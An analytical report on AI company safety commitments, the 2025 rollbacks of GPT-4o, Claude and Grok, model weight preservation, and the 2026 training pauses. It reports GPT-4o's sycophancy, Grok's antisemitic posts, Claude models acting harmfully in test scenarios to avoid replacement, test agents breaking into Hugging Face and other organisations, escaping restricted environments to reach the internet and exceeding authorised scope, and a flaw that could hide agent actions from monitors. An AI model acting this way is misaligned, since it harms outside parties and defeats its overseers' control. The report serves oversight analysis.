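On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments, were not among the six companies.

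The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Its main addition to the Seoul commitments is that people inside and outside each company check what the executives do. A board committee could learn about a dangerous test result before a release, and an auditor could find out whether the company had followed its own rules. None of the three measures sets a threshold at which a company must stop.

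Amodei writes that Anthropic had already admitted embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, and that the accord also advocated similar steps. Such evaluators could see results that a company might prefer to interpret leniently, but their access does not give them authority to shut a model down. If they found a model that should be stopped, they would still have to persuade the company or alert someone who could order it to act.

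### How far companies have kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

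In METR's comparison of 12 published frameworks, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore written rules for both parts of the promise not to "develop or deploy" a dangerous model. METR counted generously, including clauses as vague as NVIDIA's reference to pausing development "when necessary".

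These counts cover only companies' written rules. To check whether a company follows its rules, outsiders would need its test results, the dates it obtained them and a record of what it did next. Companies publish some of this. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

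Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. It must seek an outside opinion on the substance of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic withholds important information in it from the public. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request such a review at any time.

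A company can also comply with a halting rule by concluding that no model has reached the threshold. Outsiders would see the same result whether the model was safe, the tests were too weak or the company had read ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Reviewers could tell these cases apart only by examining the evidence themselves, ideally before the release.

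## The first rollbacks of large AI models and the keeping of old versions, 2025 to 2026

The rules that companies wrote after the Seoul summit mostly concern models they have not yet released. But in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had to undo changes to models that customers were already using. The faults were flattery, garbled answers and antisemitic posts, which are much less severe than the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

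### How OpenAI updated GPT-4o

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated it. Engineers trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, with reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. They tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into one candidate.

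The April candidate combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data. One new reward signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. The updated model also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

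Before the release, OpenAI checked the candidate in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
| A/B test, which compares versions among a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
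| Hands-on testing by staff | Experts' impressions of the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer internal warning about the candidate, which staff called HH. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to HH daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

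### Why no trigger stopped the update

OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it could not have set a limit for sycophancy in advance. It used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block releases. A flattering model could stay well below every threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

An automatic trigger based on the A/B test would probably not have worked either, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and flattery can raise that score. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was a symptom of the fault. The hands-on testers noticed the problem, but OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh their doubts against the test results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated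 and A/B tests over its experts.

### The rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was faulty. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began replacing the update with an earlier version. The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

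The earlier version, called GG inside OpenAI, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some. Users had been sending Sam Altman accounts of strangely intense conversations since March. If GG's sycophancy counts as part of the fault, OpenAI took weeks to detect it.

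In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a model's behaviour even when the numerical results looked good. It would also sometimes let volunteers try an update before release, and it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

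These changes give testers' impressions a formal role in release decisions, but they do not set a level of sycophancy at which OpenAI must roll back a model already in use. Neither account names the person who ordered the April rollback.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

Between August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. Reverting to older weights would not have fixed any of them.

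The first problem began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people received many bad answers.

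The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. It could make the system discard the most probable next word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

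Anthropic releases changes to small canary groups first, but its tests did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until late August. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults produced different symptoms on different kinds of chip, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

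Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service. Users still noticed another decline in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes in the programming tool and related products. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and a bug in another repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic said it would release such changes more gradually in future.

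### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it repeated the views of extremists.

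Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. If "morning" means 6 a.m. to noon Pacific time, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and deciding to disable the chatbot and doing so took the remaining 3 to 9. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still use Grok privately, so xAI had suspended only the public account. Dataconomy (2025) reported that xAI restored the account on 12 July.

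To find the cause, xAI removed instructions one at a time and compared the results. It then deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. But xAI had already told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). If that change contributed, the fault began days before the update that xAI blamed. Musk also wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). If he was right, removing the instructions addressed only part of the cause.

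### Detection time and execution time

The table shows the time from the faulty change to the start of the repair, and then to its completion. The first interval includes the time taken to notice the fault and decide what to do.

| Fault | Until the repair began | To complete the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days to the new system prompt, 4 to the rollback | About 24 hours |
| Claude's misdirected requests | 30 days | 12 to 14 days, depending on the platform |
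| Claude's stray characters | 8 days | Not published |
| Claude's compiler fault | 9 or 10 days for one model, 17 or 18 for another | Not published |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 16 hours | Not published |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 34 days | Not published |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | Not published |
| Claude Code's shorter answers | 4 days | Not published |

In the cases where both times are known, the companies took longer to arrive at a repair than to carry it out. Grok's fault was the easiest to notice because the posts were public and obviously offensive. Claude's was harder to notice because the worse answers were scattered across private conversations, and each could have been an ordinary mistake.

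Slow detection explains only part of the delay. Claude Code users complained soon after Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March 2026. The company first tried making the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. It therefore spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could have avoided the entire delay by acting on its testers' doubts before the release.

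Carrying out a fix can also be slow. Anthropic had a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025 but did not finish installing it on its own platform and Google's until 16 September, and it expected to finish on Amazon's by 18 September. A company that offers a model through several cloud services has to repair it on each one.

### Removing and restoring GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this would spare users from choosing a model for each task. Existing conversations moved to the closest version of GPT-5. OpenAI gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Software developers could still use the old models through the API.

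Users objected strongly, so Altman announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he also admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described a practical dependence on the model. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called the sudden loss "a huge blow". About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and some writers described the model as a friend. Many also resented having the choice taken away, and Lai argues that this helped turn individual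 complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. People may also exaggerate their grief in public. But the protest was large enough to change OpenAI's decision within about a day.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would remove the model on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and newer models let people select a warmer style. Business and educational customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in customised chatbots they had built.

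OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. The same share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be 800,000. Some GPT-4o users built substitutes using the API, where the model remained available. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might cope well, but some could grieve as they would for a friend.

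### The social cost of withdrawal

The two attempts suggest that notice and a usable substitute make a withdrawal easier, although the drop in GPT-4o's use also helped. Platformer argued that companies should give users at least several months' notice, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. An emergency may leave no time for notice or a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues' advice to agree on fallbacks before an incident addresses this problem for businesses, but a contract can't easily provide a fallback for someone who treats a model as a companion.

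The way a model responds to users' emotions can make it both harmful and hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer, while some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

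OpenAI said it made the August removal to simplify the product, so the protest does not show how people would react if a model were withdrawn for safety. Some would probably accept the withdrawal if the company explained the danger, but others might not believe the explanation, particularly if the model had never harmed them.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the weights and was already running the model for API customers. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, as well as those it uses significantly inside the company from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

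Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In invented test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes that preserving them will reduce this risk. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

The promise to keep weights does not mention rollback, but keeping weights gives a company more versions to return to. The promise covers models as released, not intermediate checkpoints or full training states, and it does not guarantee that customers can keep using the models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and offered API access on request, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the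 company to doing the same for other models.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. In its notices about GPT-4o, OpenAI gives dates for the end of access but does not say whether it will keep the weights. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can turn on some older models, but only for a limited transition period. A formal promise to keep weights matters less for open-weight models, because users keep their own copies.

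### Storage is cheap and serving is expensive

Storing weights takes little space by the standards of a large AI company. At the sizes per parameter that Han and colleagues give, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes for the weights

1 trillion × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes to resume training exactly.

If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, keeping the weights would cost $600 a year and keeping the full state would cost $4,200. A hundred full checkpoints would fill 1,400 terabytes and cost $420,000 a year. Anthropic calls preserving weights a "low-cost first step".

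But to answer users, a company has to load the weights into the memory of expensive chips. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, 2 terabytes of weights need at least ten chips, plus room for users' conversations. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, keeping one copy ready would cost about $263,000 a year, more than 400 times the cost of storing the weights. A popular model needs many copies. These prices are illustrative, but Anthropic confirms that it spreads its models over tens of chips or more, and that the cost of offering models grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. When Altman restored the older models in August 2025, he limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive individual plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run it).

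Serving capacity also limits an emergency rollback. The company can run the old version on the chips that served the new one, but if the old version is less efficient, the company may have to find more chips, limit usage, or leave some customers without service.

### Keeping an old version usable

An old model also has to work with current chips, software and products. The Claude faults of 2025 show that a model with correct weights can still give bad answers when the surrounding software has bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and has to test each change on all of them. Every old model it wants to keep ready adds to this testing.

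Products built around a model cause similar problems. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model because each behaves slightly differently. In April 2026 it added an instruction to write shorter answers, meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, which also hurt the coding of the older Opus 4.6. A company that runs an old model in the current version of its product may therefore get worse results than when it first released the model. To avoid this, it would have to keep each version's instructions, settings and serving software, and periodically test them together.

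### Protecting old weights from theft

Two terabytes fit on a single hard drive, and a thief with a steady connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. A stolen old model is as easy to run as a new one, and may lack safeguards that the company added later. The company therefore has to protect every copy it keeps.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have promised unconditionally to preserve model weights. The company might discover, months after release, that a model is extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help to build biological weapons. Outsiders might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out of the company. Häggström thinks that in a severe enough case Anthropic should destroy the weights.

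A reader of his essay proposed instead storing the weights offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study the fault, and deleting them after a set date. This would make theft harder but slow down returning the model to service. Deleting the weights removes the risk from copies the company controls, but also destroys evidence about what went wrong.

The preservation commitment also conflicted with Anthropic's safety policy, which required the company to delete weights it could not adequately protect. The commitment contains no exception for such weights. Both applied for almost four months, until Anthropic rewrote the safety policy in February 2026.

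Anthropic does not explain in its commitment how it protects the stored weights, how often it tests whether old models still run, or how quickly it could return one to full service. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o rollback and retirement do not give the model's size, the number of earlier versions the company keeps, or the computing capacity it reserves for them.

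## Training pauses and withheld releases, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training, testing and staff use of models that the public had never used, unlike the models repaired in 2025, which customers were already using. They also held back releases. Most of these decisions came after models had entered computer systems they were not supposed to reach.

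### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily cut off access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier it had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. The company turned these cases into new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

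OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, according to IT Brief UK. It had made the first version of the new controls deliberately strict, and later adjusted them because they interrupted the model unnecessarily. The company argued that limiting access at first had let it find gaps before more people used the model.

OpenAI's limited internal use of the model resembles a canary release. OpenAI could pause the model easily because no customers depended on it. But limited use protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach them, and in July OpenAI's agents reached an outside company.

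### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

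OpenAI had already interrupted the tests once. By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage in OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff opened a security incident on 5 July. OpenAI later said that they made repairs and let the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The repairs of 5 July might have been enough for an ordinary software fault. But an agent trying to complete a task can look for another way to do it when someone blocks the first, so staff also need to understand what it was trying to do before they restart it.

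### OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a longer pause of two weeks in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably ended before publication.

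OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and its safeguards worked. It started the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause of "frontier training efforts", which sounds broader than what OpenAI had announced. Smaller training runs continued, as did some training of Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development because of safety concerns, although the company had earlier cut off access to its long-running model.

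OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework already required it to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its own standards, but did not say it was applying this rule. In September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

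### A rule for stopping suspicious activity

OpenAI also announced a new preauthorized trigger for pausing model activity. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

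If both steps take their full time, the pause begins an hour after the monitors detect the activity. Uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous is enough reason for staff to stop it. A clinical hold on a drug trial can work the same way.

The rule's effectiveness depends on the monitoring. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored mainly internal deployment and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models above a certain capability. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The rule does not specify when staff may restart the activity, the decision that went wrong on 5 July.

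### The pause of September 2026

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff and was considering coordinating it with rival companies, but that agreement looked difficult. OpenAI paused without them nine days later.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. At the time, the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI later attributed it to the 20 September incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

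This pause was broader than the summer one because it also covered tests and use by OpenAI's own staff. It still allowed work without tools or with less capable models. OpenAI later wrote that it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests customers kept their access throughout.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired its systems and reported the flaws in outside software to those responsible for it. One of these flaws was in a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped organisations with no connection to OpenAI.

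OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company now barred models in training from accessing the internet.

OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which described a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the fixes.

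### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. This time the company acted on the warning before customers had the model, so it needed no rollback and no one lost a product they relied on. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, remained available.

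OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. The company set no release date. The post also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it reaches customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

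### Safety cases before training continues

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

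In a safety case for a training run, a developer might argue that the model cannot reach the internet. The developer would list attacks on the training environment and their results as evidence, and would have to explain why a more capable model would also fail to reach the internet. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehave.

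The proposal would require a safety case, so when it is unclear whether training is safe, training stops until someone has made the argument for continuing, whereas under an ordinary pause rule it continues until someone finds enough evidence of danger to stop it. The argument has to cover continued training because a model changes as it learns, and evidence from the first week may no longer apply in the sixth.

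OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match aviation's rigour because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A company that writes and judges its own safety case can still accept a weak one, whereas the FDA judges drug trials.

### Anthropic's summer pause

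On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. The tests required the models to run without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic then stopped some pre-release security tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. The pause lasted several weeks and became public only at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a pause in training unreleased models, but other training could continue.

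Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers safety and security tasks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, which gave managers who wanted their engineers back a reason to finish the security work. Anthropic set the criteria itself.

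### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic twice disclosed a delay in pretraining. It had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft. The prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, listed the delay among the risks to investors. Hindustan Times (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, noted the warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors.

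On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he gave two main purposes: better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than the company had reached.

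The two disclosures probably describe the same delay. Both concern a new model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, both give theft of the weights as a reason, and "more than a month" is consistent with six weeks. The dates also fit, since the company could have decided before 26 October to move a start planned for November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats them as the same delay.

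But neither passage names the model or gives the date of the decision, and only Amodei mentions alignment. Anthropic might have delayed the model by a month to reach the November date and then delayed it again, which would make the total delay at least ten weeks. Nothing in the essay suggests an earlier delay, so the tables below count only one delay.

The six-week delay is a minimum. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November but starts on 31 January, the delay will be 13 weeks. According to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

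The company is using the time to set up new computing systems that protect the weights better, Eadicicco reported. It has also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment matters because research can continue while pretraining is delayed. Staff who stayed in their old jobs could spend six weeks improving the method for the next run and recover part of the lost time once it began.

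### Anthropic's pause in general release

In the same essay, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures catch up. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had also delayed launching models for internal use.

Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Unlike the pretraining delay, the pause has no target date. It did not affect models already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, updates to its most capable models, three weeks before the pause.

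### The 2026 stops compared

| Stop | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-running model | Unwanted behaviour in internal use | Internal access | Other models | Not published |
| OpenAI: summer training pause | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Smaller training runs, existing products | Two weeks |
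| OpenAI: largest training run | The same two developments | The planned run | Smaller training runs | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training, tests and internal use with tools, for the most capable models | Work without tools, less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Public release | GPT-6 Astra | Still held on 18 November |
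| Anthropic: summer pause | Break-ins during security tests | Some security tests, higher-risk training environments | Other training, existing products | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | A higher safety standard | Start of pretraining for the next model | Existing products | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic: release pause | Safeguards had to catch up | General release of new advanced models | Models already on sale | No end date |

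| Stop | Written trigger beforehand | Who decided | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-running model | None known | OpenAI | New tests and stronger safeguards | None known |
| OpenAI: summer training pause | For Critical hacking ability, but none known for a break-in | OpenAI | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | METR and Redwood investigated the break-in |
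| OpenAI: largest training run | As above | OpenAI | Evidence from smaller runs | None known |
| OpenAI: September pause | 30-minute rule for flagged activity, but none known for the wider pause | OpenAI | Repairs after attacks by test agents | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes to flaws they had found earlier |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | None known for this fault | OpenAI | Meeting its safety standards | None known |
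| Anthropic: summer pause | None known | Anthropic | Security criteria for each reassigned team | None known |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | No, Anthropic raised its standard at the time | Anthropic | Its own satisfaction with progress | None known |
| Anthropic: release pause | None known | Anthropic | Better safeguards | None known |

Both companies were willing to stop even though no written rule clearly required it. That counts in their favour, but without such a rule, a different chief executive, or the same one in a worse financial year, could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise. OpenAI's August post and Amodei's account of the delay both use "we" and do not name the person who gave the order.

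The pauses of known length were also short. OpenAI's summer pause lasted 14 days and its September pause lasted 11. That was long enough to repair specific flaws in computer systems, but researchers are unlikely to solve a general problem with how models behave in two weeks.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Customers can see when a chatbot goes offline, but not whether a training run has started. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to post-training. In that case, the company would be describing a normal gap between runs as a safety measure.

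The prospectus is some evidence against this, because a company that makes false statements to investors risks legal action. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Another commenter expected an employee to speak out if the pause were false. But both arguments address only outright lies. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a real delay was convenient for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

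Someone with access to the training schedule and computing records could settle the matter. Anthropic has begun to host embedded evaluators. METR's researchers had already examined its data and interviewed staff from August to October, but they were measuring the pace of its research. The company has not published an outside confirmation of the delay.

### Who sets the conditions

Each company decides for itself when it has done enough to resume. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic both sets the conditions for ending the delay and judges whether it has met them.

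The companies largely accept this criticism. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He calls for mandatory testing and for a law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones.

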